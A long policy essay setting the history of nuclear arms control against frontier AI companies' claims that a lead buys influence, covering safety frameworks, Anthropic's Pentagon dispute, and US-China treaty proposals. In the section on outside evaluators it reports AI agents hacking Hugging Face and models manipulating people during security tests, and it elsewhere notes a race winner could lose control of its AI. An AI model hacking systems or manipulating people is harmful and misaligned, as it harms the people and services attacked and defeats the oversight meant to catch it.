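Stalin died in March 1953. That December President Dwight Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that governments donate uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would store it and distribute it for peaceful uses. He hoped the donations would gradually shrink the stockpiles available for bombs. To avoid the fate of the Baruch Plan, he stressed that governments could begin without first agreeing on a worldwide system of inspection.

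The Soviet Union first wanted all countries to renounce the use of nuclear weapons. Its foreign minister, Molotov, also objected that spreading reactors would spread material for bombs. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles doubted this, and an aide explained to him that Molotov was better informed. On May 1, 1954, the United States told the Soviets that it would create the agency with or without them. By early 1955 it was drafting a statute with seven friendly countries, five of which it had invited because they produced uranium.

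The US State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* describes how the Soviets gave way in steps. In November 1954 they stopped insisting that a pledge not to use nuclear weapons come first. In July 1955 they agreed to join the negotiations and offered 50 kilograms of nuclear material. In October they accepted that the IAEA should hold nuclear material and send inspectors to the countries it helped, as long as it respected those countries' sovereignty.

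According to Physics Today's *Atoms for Peace Proposal* (1955), the Soviets tried in late 1954 to put the planned International Atomic Energy Agency under the Security Council and lost, but voted for the American-backed resolution anyway. Two years later, the agency's final statute required it to report to the Council on questions of international security, as the Soviets had proposed. The Soviet Union could use its veto there, which Baruch had tried hard to prevent. The Americans could outvote the Soviets while the Soviets stayed outside the talks, but had to make concessions to bring them in.

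In October 1956, 81 countries approved the statute. The United States was the largest donor, pledging 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, while the Soviet Union pledged 50 and Britain 20. Countries could get nuclear materials, equipment and training through the agency if they let inspectors check that none of this was used for weapons. A country that took no help from the agency had to do little more than pay its dues. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had to give up a bomb or open a weapons plant to inspectors. The agency never became the great store of nuclear material that Eisenhower had imagined.

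### The test ban

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban, but the Soviets resumed in September 1961. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organization CNA, attributes the difficulties in the negotiations to doubts about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing and each side's wish to look better in public.

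The following year the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war before it agreed to withdraw them. Holloway believes the crisis gave new impetus to efforts to reduce the danger. In August 1963 the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater.

The 1963 test ban left out underground tests because the governments could not agree on inspections. Other countries could detect fallout from a test in the atmosphere, but a small underground explosion might look like an earthquake. The Soviets had offered two or three inspections a year, and the Americans wanted seven. By banning only the tests they could detect from outside, the governments avoided the trade-off between transparency and security that had made agreement so hard in 1946.

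The two sides gave up the same kinds of tests, although the United States had about eight times as many warheads. Neither had to stop developing weapons. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), by a participant in later negotiations, points out that the treaty allowed underground tests of any size and that both countries continued them intensively.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

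The United States and the Soviet Union had generally refused to give nuclear weapons to anyone else. According to *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (Selezneva, 2025), this policy began to break down in the late 1950s, when the Soviet Union promised to help China get the bomb. Meanwhile, the United States was considering ways to share nuclear weapons with its allies. It proposed a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and multinational crews, which the Soviets saw as a step toward a West German bomb.

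Between 1964 and 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union settled the question of NATO sharing. The United States gave up its plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet but could keep its own nuclear weapons in Europe and consult its allies about them. Sokov (2018), in *Once and Future Partners*, adds that the Soviet Union accepted the principle of on-site inspections in 1965. In 1967 the two countries presented a joint draft treaty but left the inspection article blank because the Americans were divided over whether Western Europe's own atomic agency could inspect its members.

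When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968, the United States still had roughly three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. The treaty did not require either country to reduce its arsenal. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain promised to negotiate toward disarmament in good faith and not to help other countries get nuclear weapons. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. France and China, which also had nuclear weapons by then, did not join until 1992.

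This was closer to the Soviet proposal of June 1947 than to the Baruch Plan. Countries would keep their own nuclear plants and admit inspectors. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who had been a scientific adviser at the UNAEC, wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that adopting similar principles in 1948 could probably have slowed the arms race considerably or even prevented it. That seems too hopeful, because Stalin was already building a bomb and inspectors could easily have missed secret plants. Fischer also notes that the 1947 proposal would have applied to the United States and the Soviet Union, while the inspections in the final treaty were for countries without nuclear weapons.

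This difference made agreement easier. The two powers did not have to show each other their weapons plants, and the treaty protected them both from more nuclear rivals. But they had not solved the problem that defeated the UNAEC, because they had agreed on rules for other countries and put off the harder question of their own bombs.

### Mutual vulnerability or useful supplies

Some researchers think the rules had to wait until the United States lost its advantage. Boudreaux and colleagues, as described by Hatz (2025) in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because the plan would have preserved American dominance. In their view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could badly hurt the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

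Another possibility is that the United States gained influence from its lead in civilian nuclear technology that it had not gained from its lead in bombs. In 1946 it had asked the Soviet Union to give up a bomb program in exchange for a distant promise. In the 1950s it offered other countries reactors and fuel, and offered its allies protection as well, so these countries could gain from accepting American conditions.

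Soviet policy toward the IAEA partly supports each explanation. By 1955 the Soviet Union had its own bombs, so joining an agency that left the American stockpile alone did not mean accepting permanent inferiority. In July 1955, the month Eisenhower met the Soviet leaders in Geneva, it agreed to take part. Holloway reports that by the mid-1950s leaders on both sides understood that nuclear war was unacceptable, and that each side knew the other understood this.

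But preventing the spread of nuclear weapons does not seem to have been the main Soviet reason for joining. In 1956 Soviet diplomats supported India's efforts to weaken the inspections. The Soviets wanted political influence in the new agency and did not want the United States to dominate peaceful nuclear energy worldwide. They also had a scientific reason. In 1954 a commission under Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, had found that Soviet scientists were falling behind in parts of nuclear physics, partly because they had no contact with colleagues abroad.

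These motives fit the supplier explanation better. The Soviets did not need American uranium, but they stood to lose influence and scientific contacts if the agency went ahead without them. In 1946, Stalin could block the Baruch Plan by refusing to join, because a plan to prevent secret bombs was nearly useless without the Soviet Union. An agency for distributing reactors could work with only American and allied support, so a Soviet refusal would have left the Americans in charge.

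The supplier explanation also accounts for why many smaller countries accepted inspection. Congress changed the law in 1954 to allow nuclear exports, and by the end of 1959 the United States had cooperation agreements with 42 countries. Under most of them, the IAEA was expected to take over the American inspections eventually. The Soviet Union had 26 agreements by 1968 but required only a promise of peaceful use and the return of used fuel. It preferred to deal directly with countries such as Egypt and Yugoslavia, and made only minor contributions through the IAEA, according to *The Soviet Union and the Atom*, a Cold War report in the CIA's files.

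American officials knew that their exports could help other countries build bombs. In 1956 John Hall, the Atomic Energy Commission's director of international activities, asked whether the United States should stop promoting nuclear energy abroad. He concluded that it should not, and the government reasoned that stopping would leave the market to suppliers who cared less about the danger. This argument was similar to the one for building the bomb first, but it was more persuasive because a supplier could attach conditions to each sale. But every sale also gave the buyer some of the technology and experience that made the American lead valuable.

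A supplier's conditions are also much weaker if someone else will sell without them. In 1963 Canada would sell uranium to France only with inspections, so France bought it from South Africa, which required none and charged a third of Canada's price. Fischer concludes that export controls mattered less in the long run than whether a country believed it needed nuclear weapons for its security.

Military protection could reduce that need, but it did not work reliably either. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, counts about 30 countries that have at least considered getting nuclear weapons since 1945, more than half of them aligned with the United States. He thinks American alliances helped prevent proliferation, but that people often give the United States too much credit. Threatening to abandon an ally may make it want a bomb even more. Once an ally has started seeking one, Lanoszka argues,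 the United States can best pressure it through its dependence on American trade and technology. In the mid-1970s the United States pressed South Korea to stop its weapons program and ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but South Korea continued to violate the inspection rules into the early 1980s.

The mutual-vulnerability explanation is stronger for the agreements of the 1960s. The test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both governments, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty served their shared interest in keeping the bomb from countries such as West Germany. The Soviets also became much more helpful at the IAEA after 1963. American reactors and fuel can't easily explain this change, because the Soviet Union had its own. But vulnerability alone was not enough, since the two countries could do each other terrible damage several years before the first of these agreements.

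The Soviet leadership also mattered. Fischer thinks Soviet participation in the IAEA would have been inconceivable in Stalin's last years. If Stalin had lived until 1960, the Soviet Union would still have had hydrogen bombs and the United States would still have had reactors to offer, but the Soviets might well have stayed out.

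## AI companies' claims that a place at the frontier buys influence

In the 1950s American officials kept exporting reactors partly because they expected other suppliers to care less about the danger. Some frontier AI developers, companies whose models are among the most capable in existence, now give a similar reason for building technology they call dangerous. They argue that a careful company has to be at the frontier to make AI safer.

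OpenAI made this argument in its 2018 Charter. The company's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge itself to deal with AGI's effects on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient," but it did not explain why advocacy would not be enough.

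Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a fuller argument. Anthropic, some of whose founders had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI, thought that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. If future models were very dangerous, proving it would also require large models. Most of this is about research, but Anthropic also hoped to affect what others did. If AI turned out to be impossible to make safe, the company would "sound the alarm" with its evidence, so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building dangerous systems.

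By 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for laws on AI. In June, OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that no single company should shape the future of AI. Three months later its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and admitted that frontier companies "largely set their own rules" for managing the risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that year along with a legislative proposal on testing frontier models, and promised substantial money to support the company's proposals.

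A company at the frontier might gain influence because rivals copy its safety practices, lawmakers rely on its evidence, or its own government needs its products badly enough to accept conditions. It might also use its lead to gain time for safety work. But evaluators, academics and campaigners without models of their own have shaped rules too, so a company's success in shaping them supports the claim only if being at the frontier helped.

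### Safety frameworks

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more dangerous and to pause if the safeguards were not ready. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In *The need for transparency in frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all had policies like its own. Anthropic wanted a law requiring such policies, partly so that companies could not stop publishing them as their models became more powerful.

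Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that several recent state laws require companies to describe their safety practices publicly. California passed one, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York's governor signed another, the RAISE Act, in December. OpenAI supports both laws and a similar measure in Illinois, according to Lehane. The best evidence for the companies' claim is that, in little more than two years, a voluntary policy at one company became common among its rivals and then compulsory in two large states.

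Anthropic did not do this alone. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, helped Anthropic develop its policy and was promoting the same idea to other companies. METR had no frontier model. Academics also had a large part in the California law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and SB 53 drew on their report. (Anthropic has since recruited Cuéllar as its first chief global affairs officer.)

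Frontier developers can use their influence to weaken rules as well as to obtain them. OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill's enforcement, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Being at the frontier did help show that the idea was practical. METR could propose that companies test their models for dangerous abilities and set thresholds in advance, but only a company with frontier models could do it. Once Anthropic had done so, its rivals could hardly argue that no company could do the same and remain a serious competitor. Politicians and academics could then write the practice into law without having a model of their own.

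### Outside evaluators

Anthropic also promised in 2023 to let an independent organization evaluate its models and safety measures. In October 2026 it gave METR staff close access to its work, and in November OpenAI announced that it too would have outside assessors, including METR. Both companies kept the right to redact some information.

The timing suggests that OpenAI copied Anthropic, but both companies had other reasons to allow outside evaluation. That summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR had investigated the attack by the end of August. Anthropic's models had manipulated people on the internet during security tests. By early September, the California legislature had passed SB 813, a bill to designate independent organizations that could assess AI risks. OpenAI would have had to do something about outside evaluation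 even if Anthropic had not acted first.

Evaluators have gained influence without building frontier models. METR gained its position by becoming good at testing other companies' models, though it depends on those companies for access, which they can narrow or withdraw unless a law prevents it. Joe Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he would soon join METR. His experience at Anthropic will presumably help him there, so at least some of METR's expertise comes from the frontier companies.

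### Evidence for lawmakers

Frontier developers learn what their new models can do before anyone else. Lehane, for example, reported OpenAI's finding that AI agents could do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days, and used it to argue that Congress should act before adjourning. An outside campaigner could have made the same argument, but would have had the evidence later.

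The companies also know enough to write specific rules. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed obligations for developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. It added that lawmakers might later need a threshold based on what models can do, because dangerous models may eventually take fewer calculations to train.

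Lawmakers who take their definitions from AI companies should worry about the companies' self-interest. In this case, the proposed limits would cover both Anthropic and OpenAI and spare small companies that could not afford the paperwork. But while the two companies may well believe in these laws, they also have a commercial reason to prefer them to acting alone, because a frontier developer loses much less from a rule that also binds its main rivals than from a promise only it keeps.

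Other people have reached lawmakers without a frontier model. Around the start of October 2026, Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Yoshua Bengio spoke to the UN Security Council about that year's AI incidents. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, was there because of his scientific reputation. He recalled that the two executives' speeches were very similar to his own (Bengio, 2026). Later that month, he and Geoffrey Hinton were among 400 scientists who called for an international AI regulator and wanted companies to make AI security breaches public (Nichols, 2026).

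Laws that passed or failed are better evidence of influence than a speech at the United Nations, because a speaker can be heard without changing policy, as Bohr was by Roosevelt. In September 2026 OpenAI formally endorsed four California bills, including SB 813, after the legislature had already passed them. Lehane acknowledged that the company had not endorsed some of them before and had changed its mind after a recent jump in capabilities. OpenAI's support might have made it easier for the governor to sign the bills, but their sponsors had found enough votes without it.

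### The dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic was better placed than most suppliers to bargain with the US military. Amodei (2026) writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) The military was using Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

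Anthropic allowed most military uses of Claude but prohibited two. It would not let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, which it considered incompatible with democratic values even where current law allowed it. It also refused to supply Claude for fully autonomous weapons, because it thought AI was not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. It offered to work with the department to make such systems more reliable, but the department declined.

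In January 2026 the department's secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered it to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the later court opinion. Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept the language. The department threatened to stop using Claude and to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk," which would make it harder for other military contractors to use its products. It also threatened to force Anthropic to remove the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats were inconsistent, since the label implied that Claude was a danger and using the Act implied that it was essential.

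This was compellence, with a clear demand and a deadline, and it failed when Anthropic refused on February 26. President Trump and Hegseth then carried out most of their threats. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using Anthropic's products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

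Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in March and again in August, when she found that the government had given little evidence for its actions. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she called the designation "unlawful retaliation." She also blocked the bans on use by other agencies and on contractors' unrelated business.

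The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government, and in April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case went on. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges considered the military's need to choose its AI suppliers during a war more important than one company's financial losses. On September 25 the court upheld that designation two to one.

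The majority's reasoning should worry any company that hopes to influence the military by supplying it. The law covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working. Anthropic argued that it had no hidden switch to turn Claude off. The majority replied that the company changes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot use old versions forever. They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought intentions were irrelevant. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law was about deliberate sabotage, while Anthropic had openly enforced the terms of a contract. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label.

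The scientists at Los Alamos lost control of the bomb once the Army had it. An AI company keeps some control of its model because customers want the next version. That control should give the company leverage, but the court treated it as a reason to exclude the company.

Anthropic's leverage was also limited because the government could buy elsewhere. When Truman cut off supplies to French troops in 1945, they had no other source and soon gave in. Amodei promised to help the department switch providers without disrupting its operations. This was responsible, since a sudden cutoff could have put soldiers in danger, but it gave the government little reason to fear losing Claude. The department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it would not let any company "dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, according to Common Dreams.

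Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, list as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the government since 2018.

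So far Anthropic has kept its limits on Claude but has not persuaded the military to adopt them. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports the company's estimate that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Being at the frontier put Anthropic in a position to refuse the military's terms, and its refusal turned a dispute over a contract clause into a public argument about surveillance and autonomous weapons. That argument may eventually lead to a law. An advocacy group could have objected to the same uses, but it would have had no contract to withhold and would probably have drawn much less attention.

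### Promises the companies loosened

A company that wants to influence others by example has to follow its own rules even when they hurt its business. In 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed its pledge to halt the development of its models if it could not control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). The pledge was the most demanding part of the policy that its rivals had copied.

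The new state laws did not prevent the change. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the developer can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains why. Anthropic got the law it had wanted to stop companies from withdrawing what they disclosed, but no law stopped them from weakening their commitments.

OpenAI has loosened its commitments too. Its Charter promises that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) cited this promise and a cap on investors' returns as evidence that the company's structure would encourage good behavior. OpenAI has since abandoned the cap. The new principles it published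 in April 2026 omit the promise, according to Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026), although the company left the old Charter on its website. Gioino's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026) reports that the company has also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement.

A mission statement is a poor guide to what a company does. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not make safe enough, and that it had done so before. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model called Astra 6.1. An article in the newsletter Transformer approved of the decision but said OpenAI should not have been the one to make it. Anthropic gave up a great deal of money to keep its limits on military use.

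The promises the companies dropped would have required them to stop competing, or at least to fall behind. This is a problem for the whole strategy, because a company whose influence depends on being at the frontier can always argue that stopping would mean losing that influence, and the argument gets stronger as the competition gets closer. American officials reasoned in much the same way in 1946, when they wanted to keep the bomb until every other country had shown good faith. A rival that understands this argument has little reason to believe a company's promise to stop.

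### Time for safety research

The companies' case for staying at the frontier is more convincing when it concerns research. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Researchers can't easily learn how a very capable model behaves by studying a weak one, and outsiders usually have less access to the capable ones.

Anthropic admitted in 2023 that this creates "a difficult trade-off," because a company that builds frontier models for safety research may also speed up the arrival of dangerous ones. A simple calculation shows what the trade-off depends on. Suppose that dangerous systems would otherwise arrive in T months, that everyone else does s units of safety work a month, and that a new company adds c units but brings the date forward by a months. The total amount of safety work increases only if

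(s + c) × (T − a) > s × T, or equivalently c × (T − a) > s × a

In an invented example, 60 months remain for safety work, with everyone else doing 10 units a month and the new company doing 2. The company does more good than harm if it shortens that time by less than 10 months. If it shortens it by a year, the total is 576 units, including 96 from its own researchers, compared with 600 if the company had never existed.

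Anthropic could reasonably reply that safety work on frontier models is worth more than other safety work, which would make c larger. But the company also has to include its indirect effects in a, such as attracting investors to AI and provoking rivals. Nobody has measured either number well, so the companies and their critics can each find assumptions that support their position.

Anthropic did try to limit the speedup. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It also generally did not publish its research on making models more capable. By March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, Anthropic had begun releasing Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Waiting kept Anthropic from starting a race itself, but it could not prevent OpenAI from doing so.

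A company six months ahead of its rivals can spend at most six months on extra safety work before they catch up. It may not dare to spend even that, because it can't be sure how far ahead it is. Benton argues that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a similar argument, mainly about states, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They expect that trying to reach AGI first would weaken both safety practices and their regulation.

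### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

On September 9, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to the risk rose sharply over the next few days. The chief executives of frontier companies added to that attention by calling for a slowdown. Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this time important staff members still at Anthropic publicly agreed that the companies might be racing toward catastrophe.

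Coxon said many of his colleagues had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own part of it as safe as possible. Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in late August. He had planned to write about the decision in more detail at some point, and Coxon's resignation prompted him to do so that week.

On October 8 Bengio published an open letter in Transformer urging people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He acknowledged that they have far more information and resources than the public, but he thought their work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the argument that each company must be first because only it can be trusted, since if every company believes this about itself, most of them are wrong.

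The companies respond that they take the danger seriously and are acting on it. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic admitted that it had no clear plan for controlling superintelligent AI. Lehane listed new safeguards at OpenAI, including monitoring the written reasoning of its Astra model and a safety test that a model must pass before the company uses it more widely internally. Both companies also want governments to regulate them, but Bengio doubts that enough regulation will arrive in time.

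The best argument for safety-minded employees to stay at an AI company is their work on safeguards. Someone has to design the monitoring and notice when it fails, and if the people who care most about safety resign, the company will give the job to someone else or do it badly. The disagreement is about what the company would do without them. They should probably stay if it would release the same models at the same time with weaker safeguards. But if it could not release the models at all, or if customers and regulators trust it mainly because such people work there, their presence helps speed up the race.

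The events of that fall don't settle the question. One person's departure rarely stops a project, as Rotblat found when he left Los Alamos. A large group that left together, or threatened to, could have much more effect, especially if it asked for something specific. The bomb's scientists were hardest to replace in 1943 and 1944, but they asked for almost nothing then. AI researchers may also have limited time to make demands, because the agents they are building can already do some of their work.

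Coxon got more attention than most outside critics because he had worked at Anthropic, so his time at the frontier did give him some influence, though only after he left. Bengio's career is also mixed evidence. He has never needed a frontier company to reach governments, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025. But LawZero is also building AI, which Bengio hopes will be safe by design, and he was partly recruiting for it. He evidently agrees with the companies that criticism alone is not enough.

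### How the companies compare with the scientists and the American government

AI companies have power that the bomb's scientists never had, because they own what they make. Szilard could only ask Truman not to use the bomb, while Anthropic could refuse to sell Claude for certain purposes. Even after the government punished it, Anthropic kept deciding how to train its models. When Oppenheimer lost his security clearance, he lost his influence over weapons policy, but a company that loses a government contract still has its models and its other customers.

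Ownership protects a company much less against a government than against a customer. The Trump administration threatened to compel Anthropic's cooperation by law, and it could exclude the company from military work within 180 days. Anthropic had to ask judges for protection, and the judges disagreed with one another. In 1945, by contrast, the American government had an army and could sign treaties, and nobody had the authority to make it give up its bombs.

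The companies also have a much smaller lead than the United States had. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did, while several AI companies release models of similar quality within months of one another. American officials kept their lead partly because they thought they had time to wait, but an AI company could lose its place after even a short pause.

The rivals that most worry an American AI company are often other American companies, which makes one part of the problem easier than it was in 1946. Nobody could make both the United States and the Soviet Union obey the same rules, but Congress could require Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to slow down together, so that none lost its place to the others by complying. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for federal safety rules, and they would give up less by accepting a law that slowed all three companies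 than by pausing alone.

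## Whether a national lead in AI could secure an international agreement

Congress could slow every American AI company at once, but it has no power over companies in China. Some people therefore want the United States to get well ahead of China and then use its lead to obtain an agreement. Others want the two countries to stop together, or the United States to let China catch up. The American lead in AI is much shorter than the atomic lead was in 1945, but the United States now has more to offer in exchange for rules.

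### Getting ahead and then offering a deal

In October 2024, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would try to gain a clear lead in AI, even if only a temporary one. The coalition would secure its own supply of chips, build quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. It would use military superiority as a threat and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, until they too preferred to stop competing with the democracies in exchange for those benefits and to avoid fighting a stronger enemy.

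Amodei compares offering other countries the benefits of AI to "Atoms for Peace," Eisenhower's 1953 proposal. The comparison works well for smaller countries, but the atomic energy agency Eisenhower proposed left the Soviet Union free to keep building bombs. Amodei would ask China to drop out of the competition, which is closer to what Baruch asked of Stalin.

The plan in Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, relies less on the rival's consent. A coalition of countries would share chips with one another, deny them to outsiders, coordinate their safety rules, defend each other, and reject AI-powered repression. Countries that were not natural allies could join later if they met the same standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, but thinks the coalition would be worth having even if all it did was limit the power of the countries that stayed out.

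Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a blunter version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to give its owner a decisive military advantage, probably enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. He doubts that any treaty could hold while the race is close, because a country that secretly resumed work might be far ahead within months. He thinks arms control in the 1980s was more stable because each side kept thousands of warheads and could gain little by cheating.

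Aschenbrenner therefore wants the United States and its allies to build a lead of perhaps two years. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs. In the meantime, the United States could use part of its lead to work on safety, for instance by pausing for six months at a dangerous point.

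Aschenbrenner claims that the United States did the same with nuclear weapons, and that this is "the only path that's been shown to work." The record only partly supports this. The United States traded peaceful nuclear technology for inspections mainly with countries that had no bombs. The Baruch Plan, its offer to the Soviet Union during the monopoly, failed, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty later let the Soviet Union keep its thousands of warheads.

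The promise not to interfere is also weak, because a decisive American advantage would leave China no way to punish the United States for breaking it. Chinese leaders who foresaw this might prefer to act while they still could. Aschenbrenner sees the offer partly as a way to prevent a last-ditch attack on Western AI projects, but he would make it only after China had lost most of its bargaining power.

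Two critics from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reject the whole approach. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls it fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's geopolitical preferences. Brakel (2024), in *Panda vs. Eagle*, replies to Aschenbrenner that cooperating with China would serve the United States much better. Rendall and colleagues add that the winner of an AI race might lose control of what it had built, a danger that the atomic monopoly did not involve. If that happened, neither country would have a lead to bargain with.

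### Agreements that do not need a winner

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction," a way to prevent anyone from winning the AI race. The name refers to the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. As Hatz summarizes it, each country would know that its rivals could attack the infrastructure its AI depended on, such as data centers, and this might deter it from trying to dominate them with superintelligence.

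This is deterrence, which is usually easier than compellence. But it requires a government to recognize when its rival is about to cross the line. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries may disagree about who is ahead. One might attack a harmless project or wait until it was too late.

The threat of sabotage is also a serious problem for Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's arguments, because China would have the most reason to sabotage a US lead big enough to make it give in. If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right that such attacks would work, the United States might never reach the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wants.

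*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would stop the race instead. The United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly lasting decades. The draft comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods.

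The proposed treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek needed for its R1 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better methods keep reducing the computing power that a given ability requires. They cite an estimate that the requirement falls to a third each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 calculations today would, five years from now, take

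10^24 ÷ 3^5 ≈ 4 × 10^21

which is too little for anyone to monitor. To enforce the restrictions, governments would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. MIRI's authors dislike restricting research, but they see no way to make a halt last without it.

They admit that the treaty would give up the American technological lead, but they don't think that lead could provide much safety. In 2025 they estimated that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, the next closest country would probably need a couple of years to catch up, so others would have to join.

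Some critics object that no country would give up a lead if a less careful one could then overtake it. MIRI answers that not every country has to join the treaty, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could detect and deter projects elsewhere. The treaty would therefore still depend on a lead, but the United States and China would share that lead. The treaty's weakest point may be that members would keep their existing chips, so one that quit could start training a dangerous model almost at once, whereas the consultants of 1946 counted on about a year's warning.

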